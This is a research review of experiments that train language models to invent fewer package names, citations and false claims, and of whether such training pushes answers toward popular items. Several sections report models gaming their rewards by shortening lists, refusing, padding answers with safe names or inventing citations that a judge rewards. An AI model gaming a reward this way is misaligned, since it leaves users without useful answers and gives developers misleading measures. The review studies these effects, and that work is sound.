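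One of Kaplan's results suggests testing reasoning models with reasoning both on and off. When Qwen3.5-9B reasoned before answering, the harmful training barely showed in its answers until 90% of the advice was harmful. With reasoning off, its answers shifted steadily as the harmful share rose. A preference for popular packages might also stay hidden while a model has time to consider alternatives, then appear when a user turns reasoning off to save money, but nobody has tested this.

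### Reading the results

The table below shows four possible sets of first answers to 100 niche requests. In each "after" row, invented names have fallen from 30 to 5.

| Result | Suitable niche package | Popular but unsuitable | Invented | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40 | 25 | 30 | 5 |
| After, spread in proportion | 54 | 34 | 5 | 7 |
| After, popularity shift | 38 | 52 | 5 | 5 |
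| After, abstention | 18 | 25 | 5 | 52 |

In the proportional case, the other answers keep their ratios, as in Case A. Niche recall rises by 14 points, and popular answers rise from 25 to 34. A developer who looked only at the popular answers would see a shift toward popular packages, even though the model favors them over niche ones no more than before. Users still get more unsuitable popular answers, which is a reason to report the counts as well as the ratio.

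In the popularity-shift row, popular answers have replaced nearly all the lost inventions. Niche recall is 38% instead of 40%, but a penalty that affected only invented names would have raised it to 54%. A developer who expected a harmless penalty to leave niche recall unchanged could therefore miss the shift, and should compare it with the proportional case as well as with the random copy.

Niche packages make up about 42% of the real names in both the abstention row and the popularity-shift row. The rows differ in the number of popular answers, which stays at 25 when the model abstains and doubles when it turns to popular packages. If niche answers are lost to abstention, penalizing abstentions should recover some of them, provided the model can tell real niche names from invented ones.

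The penalty might only shorten the model's lists. If the model now gives one name where it used to give three, and the first name is as good as before, niche recall stays the same for the first name but falls for the full list. If the first name is also a more popular and less suitable choice than before, the penalty has done more than shorten the list.

If the number of distinct first choices falls but average popularity and the number of unsuitable popular answers stay the same, the model is choosing from a narrower set of names but has not shifted toward popular ones.

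When the test finds no clear effect, what the developer can conclude depends on the margin of error. If the 95% interval for the change in niche recall runs from −2 to +3 points, a fall of more than 2 points is unlikely. If it runs from −9 to +8, a model that started at 40% could have lost 9 points, almost a quarter of its correct niche answers.

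## What happens to useful packages when invented ones are reduced

Several research teams have made models invent packages less often, and some counted the real packages that remained. None reported how popular those packages were. Their experiments can therefore show how much usefulness a model loses as it invents less, but not whether the lost packages are less popular ones like segyio.

### Fine-tuning on answers without invented names

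In the largest training experiment, Spracklen and colleagues fine-tuned two small open models on 560,000 filtered samples from their earlier test of 16 models. Each sample paired a programming request or a piece of code with a list of packages.

| | DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | CodeLlama 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Invented share of packages, before | 16.14% | 26.28% |
| Invented share of packages, after | 2.66% | 10.27% |
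| HumanEval score, before | 51.4% | 19.6% |
| HumanEval score, after | 25.3% | 16.4% |

After fine-tuning, DeepSeek Coder invented a smaller share of its packages than GPT-4 Turbo, which had the lowest rate of the original 16 models at 3.59%. But DeepSeek Coder's score on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, fell by half.

HumanEval mostly asks for small functions that need no packages, so the lower score doesn't show that the model forgot useful ones. A more likely cause is that the models practiced listing packages instead of writing programs. Liu and colleagues saw a more extreme version of this when they fine-tuned three models in much the same way, on only 50 requests at a time. When asked afterward for installation commands, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B gave almost no package names, real or invented.

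Their results are also a reason for caution about the 2.66%. In their version of the experiment, DeepSeek Coder's invention rate fell from 40.9% to 1.9% on the training requests, but only from 44.1% to 21.4% on new ones. Spracklen and colleagues don't mention setting any requests aside for testing, so their models may have been trained on answers to the test requests. They used a far larger training set, which probably helped the models generalize, but the rate on new requests could still be well above 2.66%.

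The published figures don't show which real packages the fine-tuned models still named. Spracklen and colleagues counted the distinct names the original models produced, but they didn't repeat the count after fine-tuning or check how often the packages were downloaded. If the models did shift toward popular packages, removing invented names might not be the only reason, because the models were also learning to copy other models' choices. A single model wrote at most 38,400 programs, with two package lists for each, so most of the 560,000 fine-tuning samples must have come from other models.

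The way developers filter the answers matters too. Suppose each answer lists three packages, either all popular or all niche, in the worked example's 60/40 split. Each popular name has a 99% chance of being real, and each niche name 70%. If the developer deletes only the invented names, niche packages make up 32.0% of the real names left, as before. If the developer instead discards every answer that contains an invented name, 0.99³ = 97.0% of the popular lists survive but only 0.70³ = 34.3% of the niche ones. The niche share of the training data is then

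$$\frac{0.40 \times 0.343}{0.60 \times 0.970 + 0.40 \times 0.343} = 19.1\%$$

So discarding whole answers would teach a model to favor popular packages, even though popularity plays no part in the filtering. Spracklen and colleagues write that they kept the "valid responses", which suggests they discarded whole answers, but they don't say so explicitly.

They also asked four of the original models whether particular packages were valid. DeepSeek Coder was right more than 75% of the time, while CodeLlama called most packages valid, including invented ones. Based on the worked example, fine-tuning should help more when a model can tell real names from invented ones. The results fit this, since DeepSeek Coder's invention rate fell by 84%, compared with 61% for CodeLlama, but two models are too few to establish the pattern.

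### How many real names remain

Djire and colleagues give the fullest count of the real package names lost when defenses reduce invented ones. They tested seven defenses on eight small open models in four programming languages, and their results show that a lower invention rate can hide a large loss of real names. All seven defenses act while the model is answering, so the results can't show what a penalty during training would do.

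Greedy decoding, nudging and retrieval illustrate the range. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token instead of sampling from the likely ones. Nudging takes the next token from a second model whenever the first isn't confident. For Python, the results were:

| Method | Names given | Share invented | Real names left | Real names lost per invented name removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
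| Ordinary decoding | 79,965 | 24.7% | 60,189 | – |
| Greedy decoding | 47,796 | 19.3% | about 38,600 | 2.0 |
| Nudging | 17,628 | 21.3% | about 13,900 | 2.9 |
| Retrieval | 59,910 | 11.5% | about 53,000 | 0.6 |

The last two columns follow from the first two. The figures for the defenses are approximate, because some of the published rates appear to be averages across the models rather than shares of the total.

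Ordinary decoding gave about three real names for every invented one, so deleting names at random would lose three real names for each invented name removed. Nudging did hardly better than random deletion, lowering the invention rate only from 24.7% to 21.3% while removing more than three-quarters of the real names. Retrieval removed more inventions than greedy decoding and kept far more real names. But in JavaScript, retrieval raised the invention rate in seven of the eight models, and by 12.7 percentage points on average, perhaps because of a fault in the index.

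The totals may exaggerate how much the lists shrank. Under ordinary decoding, the totals and average list lengths imply about 3,000 answers from each of four models but only 1,500 from each of the others. If the number of answers also differed between defenses, part of the drop in total names would be due to fewer answers rather than shorter lists.

A model can easily reduce its inventions by writing shorter lists, because inventions cluster in long ones. The smallest Qwen model invented 35.1% of all the Python packages it named, but the average rate per answer was 21.1%, so its longer lists contained a disproportionate share of the inventions. A model penalized for naming packages that don't exist could therefore learn to stop after one or two safe names.

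Greedy decoding could also shift recommendations toward popular packages without training. If a model's first choice is NumPy 60% of the time and segyio 40%, greedy decoding will generally give NumPy every time. Djire and colleagues recommend greedy decoding as a fallback, but they didn't check whether it shifted recommendations toward more popular packages.

The invention rate can also fall because a model adds real names. In another test, Djire and colleagues told the models to install and use packages that don't exist. Self-refinement lowered Llama 3.1 8B's invention rate in Python from 71.4% to 32.5%. Yet the number of invented names fell only from 1,275 to 1,069, while real names rose from 510 to 2,219. A model can likewise reduce a penalty based on the share of invented names in a list by adding a real package such as NumPy to every answer.

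### Whether the remaining names suit the request

A real package may still be the wrong one, so Djire and colleagues introduced a Package Utility score. They had written each request from the description of one package, called the seed. For each request, they built a reference set from the seed and the packages with the most similar descriptions. If G is the set of packages that the model names and R is the reference set, then

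$$\text{precision} = \frac{|G \cap R|}{|G|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|G \cap R|}{|R|}, \qquad \text{utility} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

For example, a model that names three packages, one of which is in a reference set of ten, has a precision of 33%, a recall of 10% and a utility of 15%. An empty answer has a utility of zero, so a model can't score well by naming nothing.

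Average recall was 23.4% when the reference set held only the seed and 2.7% when it held ten packages. No defense averaged more than 8% against ten packages. Recall against ten packages is low partly because of list length. A model that names three packages can't recall more than 30% of a set of ten, even if all three are excellent choices.

The models also rarely named the similar packages. Recall was 23.4% against one package, or 0.234 matches per answer, and 2.7% against ten, or 0.27 matches per answer. Adding nine packages to the reference set thus added only about 0.04 matches per answer, or roughly 0.4% per added package on average.

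Low recall could reflect sound recommendations as easily as a preference for popular packages. The gap resembles popularity bias because the seeds came from the 1,000 most popular packages in each registry, and the similar packages may be much less known. But the researchers based each request on the seed's description, so the seed should usually fit it best. A package with a similar description may also be an abandoned copy that no one should recommend.

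Greedy decoding had the highest average utility with every reference set the researchers built. The seeds may have helped it, because a popular package was the intended answer to every request, and a model's most probable name is more likely to be right when the right answer is popular. Requests like the geophysicist's could reverse the result. Djire and colleagues appear not to have scored retrieval for utility, although it kept more real names than any other defense.

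In one version of the score, the reference set held the packages that the same model then used to write the program. Average utility was 21.0%, compared with 4.3% for a reference set of ten similar packages. This shows that the models often use what they recommend, but a model that recommends NumPy and then uses it scores well even if segyio would have been better.

### Editing a model instead of retraining it

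Liu and colleagues tried to reduce invented package names without the damage that full fine-tuning can cause. Their method, BOUND, finds the five parts of the network that most affect the model's preference for invented names over real ones. It then trains small additions to those parts without changing the original weights. The training data consists of 50 requests and the real and invented packages that the model named in five attempts at each.

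They tested the edited models on hundreds of new requests, many of which probably called for packages that the edits never touched:

| Model | Invented share of packages | Answers with at least one real package |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 44.1% → 17.1% | 79.8% → 89.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.0% → 19.6% | 81.8% → 83.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.6% → 9.3% | 79.9% → 74.3% |

The invention rates are high because Liu and colleagues chose requests that often led the models to invent names. HumanEval scores changed by less than 1.4 points, so BOUND largely avoided the damage to coding ability that Spracklen and colleagues saw. Two models also became more likely to name something real, but Qwen3, whose inventions fell the most, became less likely to.

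ROME, an older editing method that the researchers used for comparison, did much worse. It cut the share of Llama's answers that contained an invented name from 84% to 16%, which would look like a success on its own, but the share that contained a real name fell from 82% to 1.5%.

BOUND needs both the part that reinforces real names and the part that suppresses invented ones. In the earlier ablation, models without the reinforcing part largely stopped naming packages. Without the suppressing part, invented names averaged 56% of packages in a sample of the new requests, compared with 44% for the unedited models on the full set. Making real names more likely therefore didn't displace the invented ones in this case.

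The share of answers with at least one real package is a weak measure of usefulness, because a model that answered NumPy to every request would score 100%. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, Llama named cffi, a widely used library for calling C code, when asked for tools to work with a weather center's software. BOUND would treat cffi as a real name to reinforce, even though it has no particular connection to weather.

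BOUND could also reinforce a real name that belongs to the wrong package, such as tabula instead of tabula-py. Restricting decoding to registered names, as *PackMonitor* does, would allow the same mistake.

BOUND might protect niche packages because its training target appears to list each real package once, however many of the five attempts included it. Training would then reinforce a niche package that appeared in one attempt as much as a popular one, such as NumPy, that appeared in all five. Nobody has tested whether this keeps more niche packages in the model's answers.

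### Rust and the risk of counting correct code as invention

In *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026) extended the question to Rust, whose packages are called crates. They gave six models 2,794 programming tasks, extracted 48,494 crate names from the resulting code, and counted 22.23% of them as invented. Nearly half of the names counted as invented were real modules, such as `thread`, which is part of Rust's standard library. The researchers concluded that the models confuse modules with separate crates.

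Much of this may be measurement error. A Rust program that has imported the standard thread module can correctly use "thread::spawn", but the researchers' parser treats a name before a double colon as a crate, so it would count "thread" as one. They don't describe any check for an earlier import. Five of the ten most common "inventions" are standard Rust types with a stray "t" in front, such as trefcell and thashset. The "t" appears to come from a tab character, often stored as "\t", that the parser misread as part of the name.

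Such errors would also explain why the invention rate barely depended on the model. Qwen2.5-Coder had a rate of 20.41% with 0.5 billion parameters and 20.07% with 32 billion. But Djire and colleagues, who asked models to list crates instead of extracting the names from code, found rates of 63.1% for a general-purpose Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and 33.7% for one with 3 billion. If training penalized invented names, the parser's errors would cause correct answers to be penalized, as an outdated package list would.

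Zheng and colleagues also tried two defenses on three open models. Self-refinement lowered the measured invention rate by 2.2 to 3.3 percentage points. Retrieval lowered it by 1.9 and 1.0 points in two models and raised it by 0.3 in the third. One would expect such small effects if much of the measured rate came from the parser, since no defense can remove an invention that the model didn't make.

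Zheng and colleagues' retrieval method favors familiar tools by design. It could suggest only the 10,000 most downloaded crates, and the prompt instructed the model to use the standard library instead of external crates whenever a short list of standard modules covered the task. That is often good advice, but it could also steer a model away from a specialist crate that does the job better. The researchers judged the defenses only by invention rates, so they would not have detected a shift away from better crates.

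### Why shorter lists don't yet show a popularity shift

Losing the same number of real names can shift a model's recommendations toward popular packages, away from them, or not at all. Suppose a model answers the geophysicist with NumPy, segyio and an invented name, in that order. If training shortens its answers to the first name, the user loses segyio and keeps NumPy. If the model had listed segyio first, the user would keep the better answer and lose NumPy. In Djire and colleagues' test, greedy decoding removed about 21,600 real Python names from the answers, but the totals don't show whether those were mostly niche packages or extra mentions of popular ones.

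Part of this gap would be easy to close. Djire and colleagues have published their code and data, so anyone could rerun the models and look up the download counts of the real packages in the output. This would show which packages each defense removes, but not how training changes a model's preferences.

The two fine-tuned models that Spracklen and colleagues promised to release would provide better evidence. Another team could give each model and its original the same requests for niche packages and compare the answers. The team could also fine-tune a new copy of the original on the same samples with the invented names left in, to separate the effect of removing those names from the effect of copying other models' lists. If the released model named fewer niche packages than the new copy, the filtering would be the likely cause.

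## What happens to rare facts and obscure citations

Most of the package experiments counted the real names that remained but didn't check whether the answers still suited the request. Researchers who train models to make fewer false statements have measured both. Their rewards are broader than an existence penalty because they penalize a wrong birthday for a real person as well as a made-up person. Models may respond differently to this broader penalty than to one on invented names alone.

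### True statements that miss the question

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used RL to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on questions that call for long answers. A program called VeriScore split each answer into separate claims and looked for evidence for each one with a web search. If an answer y makes T claims and the search supports F of them, the full reward is

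$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbf{1}[y \text{ beats the original model's answer}]$$

The first term rewards precision, the second rewards detail, and the third rewards relevance and general quality, as judged by the original model. Setting λ or μ to zero removes a term. The researchers tested several versions on six sets of questions, with GPT-4o choosing between each answer and the original model's:

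| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Wins against original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision, detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision, relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
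| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone raised precision by 24.7 points and increased the number of true claims in the answers. But GPT-4o usually rated the original model's answers higher. Adding the detail reward improved both factual measures but made the answers less useful, because the model padded them with true but general statements. When asked who Leon Wildes is in an early run, the model identified him as an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

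That answer has the same fault as recommending NumPy to the geophysicist. The model moved from an obscure subject to a broader one it could discuss safely, and a check for truth alone could not detect the change. This is only an anecdote, though, and Chen and colleagues did not measure how popular the subjects in the answers were.

The relevance reward undid most of the damage but lowered precision by 1.6 points. It could not fully offset a heavy detail reward. With λ at 0.1, the model made 88% more true claims than the original but lost more than half of the comparisons.

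Part of the precision gain came before RL. Chen and colleagues first sampled ten answers to each training question and fine-tuned the model on the most precise one. This raised precision by 10.9 points and cut supported claims from 23.5 to 17.5, probably because an answer with fewer claims has fewer chances to contain an error. The fine-tuned model won 51.0% of its comparisons. If every version in the table started from this model, as the main version did, training on precision alone lowered the win rate by 7.5 points.

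The precision formula may explain why the RL answers then grew longer. Because of the 1 in the denominator, an answer with one true claim scores 1/2, one with ten scores 10/11, and one with fifty scores 50/51. Adding true claims therefore raises the score even without the detail term. An existence penalty alone doesn't reward adding true claims, because an answer that names nothing already avoids the penalty.

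Controlling length doesn't guarantee relevance either. Chen and colleagues also tried DPO on pairs that differed in precision but were within about 10% of each other in length. Precision rose to 67.8% and the model still made more supported claims than the original, but it won only 37.8% of its comparisons.

### Avoiding errors by saying less

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two small reasoning models, MiMo-7B and Qwen3-4B, in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*. The models learned to avoid errors by giving shorter answers. A long-form answer earned 1 point if every claim was supported and 0 otherwise, minus up to 0.2 for giving little detail and up to 0.2 for bad formatting. The researchers also dropped the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

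Multiplying the average number of claims by the share that were correct gives the number of true and false claims per answer before and after training:

| Questions | Model | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies (FActScore) | MiMo-7B | 3.8 → 3.1 | 15.9 → 8.2 |
| Biographies (FActScore) | Qwen3-4B | 4.8 → 6.1 | 11.8 → 1.9 |
| General topics (LongFact) | MiMo-7B | 19.7 → 14.5 | 3.6 → 1.4 |
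| General topics (LongFact) | Qwen3-4B | 20.3 → 14.3 | 2.3 → 0.4 |

On general topics, where most claims were already correct, MiMo lost about 2.4 true claims for each false one removed, and Qwen3 lost about 3.2. On biographies, where most claims were wrong, both models removed many errors and lost few or no true claims. Qwen3's gain in true claims depended on the training setup. When the reward was based only on the final answer, not the reasoning, Qwen3 ended with 2.7 true claims per biography.

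Some of the improvement came from refusals. The trained Qwen3 refused to write roughly 30% of the biographies, and Wang and colleagues counted each refusal as fully correct. Its accuracy on biographies rose from 5% to 44%, so only about 14 of those 44 points came from biographies it wrote without an error.

The reward also encourages brevity more for obscure subjects than for famous ones, although it contains no measure of popularity. Suppose a short answer makes one claim and loses the full 0.2 for lack of detail, while a detailed answer makes ten claims and loses nothing. If each claim is independently correct with probability p, the short answer earns p − 0.2 on average and the detailed one earns p¹⁰:

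| Chance that each claim is correct | Short answer | Detailed answer |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| 95% | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 0.11 |

The detailed answer is better only when p is above about 97.5%. A model could therefore learn to write at length about famous people, whom it usually gets right, and say very little about obscure ones. Wang and colleagues did not sort their results by fame, so this remains a prediction.

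*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024), an older study, contains one example of the pattern. It added preference pairs for factual accuracy to the ordinary training of Llama-2 70B. Asked for a biography of Marianne McAndrew, a name that rarely appears in text, the ordinary model wrote a detailed answer with many errors, while the model trained for accuracy wrote a shorter one. Both wrote detailed and mostly correct biographies of the better-known Ji Sung. Even if it left out some details about obscure people, the model trained for accuracy gave slightly more correct facts on average across 183 biographies than the ordinary one (25.9 against 24.6) and fewer wrong ones (28.5 against 35.0).

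Wang and colleagues tried to restore detail by rewarding the number of claims relative to the model's answers before training. The answers grew longer late in training, but this version had the lowest accuracy on all three sets of long questions, probably because the reward counted false claims as well as true ones. Chen and colleagues' detail reward counted only supported claims, and even at its higher weight the model made fewer unsupported claims than the original model. For package lists, this suggests rewarding only additional names that exist and suit the request, because rewarding length alone would encourage invented names and rewarding any real name would encourage padding with popular packages such as NumPy.

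On the short questions, abstaining can remove many errors while losing few correct answers. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a refusal and 0 for a wrong answer, so guessing was worthwhile whenever the chance of being right was above 10%. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, Qwen3's wrong answers fell from 70.6% to 13.0% of the total and its right answers from 2.7% to 1.8%. About 12% of the answers it still gave were right, close to the threshold set by the reward. MiMo's right answers rose slightly, from 1.9% to 2.2%. On the easier TriviaQA, both models gave more right answers after training.

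MiMo learned to refuse before it learned to answer better, so testing an early checkpoint for a popularity shift may show mostly abstention. In a separate experiment, half of the training prompts included an instruction to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. When the test prompts left out this instruction, the model failed on every unanswerable question. A test should therefore include the same niche requests with and without the instruction, because they could produce abstentions with it and invented or popular names without it.

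### Fine-tuning on familiar facts

Developers can also favor popular material when they choose training data, even if no reward depends on popularity. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, found that fine-tuning on well-known facts made models more accurate than fine-tuning on obscure facts, even though both sets of facts were true.

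Their cleanest experiment used only questions about countries, sports and occupations whose answers were "USA", "soccer" and "actor". They split these questions by the popularity of the subject. The popular half asked for Vanessa Angel's occupation, for example, and the obscure half asked for Edwin Wallock's. They fine-tuned models on each half, then tested them on questions with different answers. Accuracy was 44.5% after training on the popular half and 37.4% after training on the obscure half.

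Their explanation is that models learn a shortcut from obscure examples. A model trained on a lot of text about Vanessa Angel can get "actor" from her name. If it has seen very little about Edwin Wallock, his name doesn't help much, but the model can still learn to answer "actor" to questions about occupations. It may then use this shortcut for a person whose real occupation it could have recalled.

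Ghosal and colleagues prove that this can happen in a simplified network with one attention layer, which assigns weights to the words in a question. In this network, each training step changes the weight on the subject's name in proportion to

$$s_{\text{rel}} - p_{\text{rel}}$$

where s_rel measures how much the name helps to produce the right answer and p_rel measures how much the wording of the question helps. With an obscure name, the difference is more likely to be negative, and the step then shifts weight from the name to the wording. This affects every question of the same type, because they share that wording.

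The more often a fact appears in pretraining, the more strongly the network tends to store it. In the construction that Ghosal and colleagues use, the network gets a fact stored with strength S wrong once the attention on the name falls to d/S or below, where d is a constant. If d is 1, the network gets a fact with S = 10 wrong once that attention falls to 10%, and a fact with S = 2 wrong once it falls to 50%. The network still stores the weaker fact at that point, but the fact no longer determines the answer.

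Measurements on a Llama model fit this account, because the model gave less attention to names after training on the obscure half of the data. The choice of training data made little difference on the most popular fifth of the test questions, but the difference grew as the researchers included less popular ones. Training on popular facts therefore mainly helped the model with less popular facts. In tests on larger question sets, a random half of the data, which still included obscure examples, worked almost as well as the most popular half.

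A developer who selects training data by the accuracy it produces would therefore tend to drop obscure examples. That improves answers about obscure subjects in these trivia questions, but the result may not hold for packages. In the controlled experiment, the subjects of the questions differed in popularity, and both halves had the same answers. In a package request, the popular item is the answer, so fine-tuning on a thousand requests answered with NumPy would make NumPy itself more likely, regardless of the effect on the model's attention.

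Training on niche names has a different risk. If the model has seen little about those names, it may learn to write something that merely looks right for the task, and so invent more. Lin and colleagues saw a similar problem in a smaller experiment with Llama-2 7B. The model got 55.4% of the facts in its biographies right when it could look things up and 39.1% when it could not. After DPO training that favored the looked-up biographies over the model's own, it got only 23.5% right from memory. After DPO training on pairs of its own biographies, with the more accurate one favored, it got 41.6% right.

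Lin and colleagues concluded that developers should train a model on its own answers where facts matter. Researchers in the package studies did something similar by reinforcing real names the model had already given. This avoids teaching the model to produce names it doesn't know, but if the model never suggests segyio, that name is never reinforced.

### Invented citations about obscure work

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, compared how often models invent citations when asked about well-known, obscure and nonexistent work. The study used 900 questions, with 100 of each kind in each of three fields (US federal case law, science and medicine). Obscure works had between 2 and 49 citations. Naboulsi registered the hypotheses and analysis before collecting any answers, then tested twelve checkpoints from three model families, covering the base model and the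 versions after fine-tuning, DPO and the last stage of training.

The prompt made a large difference. The table shows the share of answers that contained at least one invented citation, with base and later checkpoints combined:

| Prompt | Well-known work | Obscure work | Nonexistent work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 16.2% | 29.4% | 55.0% |
| Asks for at least two citations | 44.9% | 50.9% | 60.8% |
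| Asks for a long, detailed answer | 13.8% | 30.3% | 68.1% |
| Prefers admitting uncertainty to a wrong citation | 11.4% | 8.2% | 13.9% |

For obscure work, the estimated rate across all four prompts rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% in the final ones. With three more checkpoints included, the rise was smaller, from 8.1% to 44.8%. The base models rarely cited anything, so their lower rate doesn't necessarily mean they were more careful. The OLMo 2 base model gave a citation in 5.3% of its answers, compared with 76% for the final version.

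Asking for citations raised the invention rate further. Across all questions, models that had been through any later training had a rate of 34.2% when given the question alone and 73.7% when also asked for citations. Asking for a longer answer instead raised the rate only to about 45%, so length doesn't explain most of the increase.

Ordinary training seems to have made the models invent more citations, with no special effect on obscure subjects. Naboulsi had predicted that later training would increase invented citations most for obscure work. With twelve checkpoints, the rise for obscure work was statistically indistinguishable from the rise for well-known work. With fifteen, it was slightly less steep for obscure work, but the difference was still not significant.

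The exact rates are uncertain because an AI judge with web search decided which citations were invented. In a check against Naboulsi's own labels, about 80% of the citations the judge labeled as invented really were, and the judge caught 78% of the invented citations. The differences between prompts and between training stages are more reliable than the rates.

These models had been through general-purpose training, and Naboulsi did not add a penalty for invented citations or change any other reward. The results therefore describe the kind of model to which a developer might apply such a penalty, but don't directly show what it would do. They do suggest what could go wrong if nothing checks whether sources exist. Naboulsi built a simple judge that looked at surface features, such as the number and format of citations, but not at whether the sources existed. It rated a final model's answer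 above the base model's in 86% of pairs, but in 52% when both answers had the same number of citations. A reward like this would encourage a model to cite more, whether or not the citations were real. Naboulsi did not show that such a reward caused the inventions, and notes that the models may have been following the instruction to cite.

The row on admitting uncertainty resembles Case B, in which the model can't separate its invented niche names from its real ones. Compared with the question alone, that prompt cut inventions about as much for obscure work (72%) as for nonexistent work (75%), but by only 29% for well-known work. The share of answers that cited anything also fell from 68% to 32%. Some of the lost citations may have been correct references to obscure work, but the published rates for each kind of question count only inventions.

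Naboulsi also ran a version of the check for telling invented names from obscure real ones, using a probe on the activations of Tülu 3 8B, one of the final models. On questions about obscure and nonexistent work, the probe separated invented from real citations in the model's own answers with an AUROC of 0.895. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, a cutoff that rejects 90% of the invented citations would also reject about 31% of the real ones. The activations may therefore contain information that training could use to avoid penalizing many obscure references. However, the probe may partly be detecting the kind of question, since questions about nonexistent work have no correct citation. A probe trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance on citations, so a developer should train the probe on the kind of name that the penalty covers.

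Asking the same questions about obscure work before and after an existence penalty would also test for a popularity shift in citations.

### Requiring a search result for each citation

Some developers check citations during training. In *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate*, Su, Guo and colleagues (2026) used RL to train one agent to write peer reviews and another to answer them. The instructions require each agent to search an index of 593,092 computer science papers at least once, and the reward system compares the agent's citations with its search record. This can be stricter than penalizing citations to papers that don't exist, because a real paper cited from memory may fail the check if it never appeared in a search.

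Searching could protect obscure papers by making them as easy to cite correctly as famous ones. In the worked example, the penalty favored popular names only because attempts at niche names failed more often, so equal failure rates would remove the shift. Su and colleagues' search tool ranks papers by how closely a summary matches the meaning of the query, so it does not directly favor highly cited work.

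The index and the queries still limit what the agent can cite. The reviewing agent can find only papers that appeared at least 120 days before the conference's submission deadline, which excludes the newest work, much of which has few citations so far. The agent also writes its own queries, so if an agent that recommends packages searches for "numerical arrays" when the user needs to read a seismic file, even a perfect index will return NumPy. Models can also favor the same few items even when they can see every option, as the earlier experiment with 30 visible papers showed.

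### Whether alignment suppresses rare knowledge

Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) make a broader claim about all training after pretraining. In their survey, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, they argue that alignment, which includes instruction tuning and learning from human feedback, suppresses rare knowledge in two ways. Models learn to hedge or abstain on obscure questions to avoid being wrong, or they settle into a generic style that leaves out rare details. Badhe and colleagues attribute this partly to reward models trained mostly on common topics.

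The experiments on factual accuracy partly fit the claim about abstention. Wang and colleagues' models learned to refuse when the reward made a refusal worth more than an error. But after general-purpose training, the models Naboulsi tested cited sources far more often and invented many more citations about obscure work. Whether a model becomes more cautious about rare subjects therefore seems to depend on what its training rewards, and alignment is too broad an explanation.

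The reply about Leon Wildes and the shortcut that Ghosal and colleagues describe give some support to the claim about generic answers. Both times, the model gave a safer or more typical answer than the question required. But neither is an unavoidable result of alignment, because Chen and colleagues' relevance reward largely corrected the first problem and the shortcut came from the choice of fine-tuning examples.

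Training can suppress a fact without erasing it. A developer can check for this by asking the model the same obscure question many times before and after training. If the right answer falls from 30 times in 100 to 5, the model can still produce it, and a different reward might make it more frequent again.

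## What training language models as recommenders shows

None of the training experiments on packages or facts measured whether the model's answers shifted toward popular choices. Researchers who train language models to recommend films, books or cosmetics often do measure this. It is easier in their setting because the catalog is fixed, usage records show how often people chose each item, and the training signal is explicit. But most of these models can't recommend anything outside the catalog, so the experiments show how training affects the popularity of recommendations when there are no invented names to penalize.

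### Rejecting items at random

Developers often train such a recommender in two stages. They first fine-tune the model to predict the next item in a user's history, such as the next film the user watched. They then apply DPO, with the user's actual next item as the preferred answer and some other item from the catalog as the rejected one.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *SPRec* that the second stage favors popular items if developers pick the rejected items at random. In one test, they balanced the preferred items across popularity groups, but DPO still concentrated the recommendations on the most popular group.

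Their explanation builds on the formula for the ideal trained model. For a given user, let p(y) be the probability that item y is the preferred answer in a training pair, and q(y) the probability that it is the rejected one. If a pair contains items a and b, the odds that a is the preferred one are p(a)q(b) to p(b)q(a). The reward that reproduces these odds is log(p/q) plus a constant, and putting it into the formula gives

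$$\pi(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose a user is four times as likely to choose a blockbuster next as a cult film, and the fine-tuned model has learned this ratio. If rejected films are drawn at random, both films have the same probability q of being drawn. With β = 0.5, DPO then multiplies the ratio by 4² = 16, so the model recommends the blockbuster 64 times as often as the cult film.

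SPRec's remedy is to use the model's own recommendations as the rejected items, so a film that the model recommends often also appears often as a rejected answer. In the example, q matches p, so the ratio stays at 4. If the model had been recommending the blockbuster eight times as often, the same training would cut the ratio from 8 to 2, or to 4 with β = 1.

Gao and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.2 1B, alternating fine-tuning and DPO for five rounds. The table shows the share of all recommendations that went to the three items each model recommended most:

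| Dataset | Fine-tuning only | DPO, random rejected items | DPO, model's own outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens (films) | 27.1% | 22.2% | 15.1% |
| Goodreads (books) | 29.7% | 33.8% | 21.7% |
| Amazon (CDs and vinyl) | 23.6% | 25.4% | 16.7% |
| Steam (games) | 39.1% | 25.3% | 25.6% |

Rejecting the model's own outputs reduced concentration on all four datasets. Random rejection increased it on two and reduced it on the other two, so the harm was much less consistent than the balanced test suggests.

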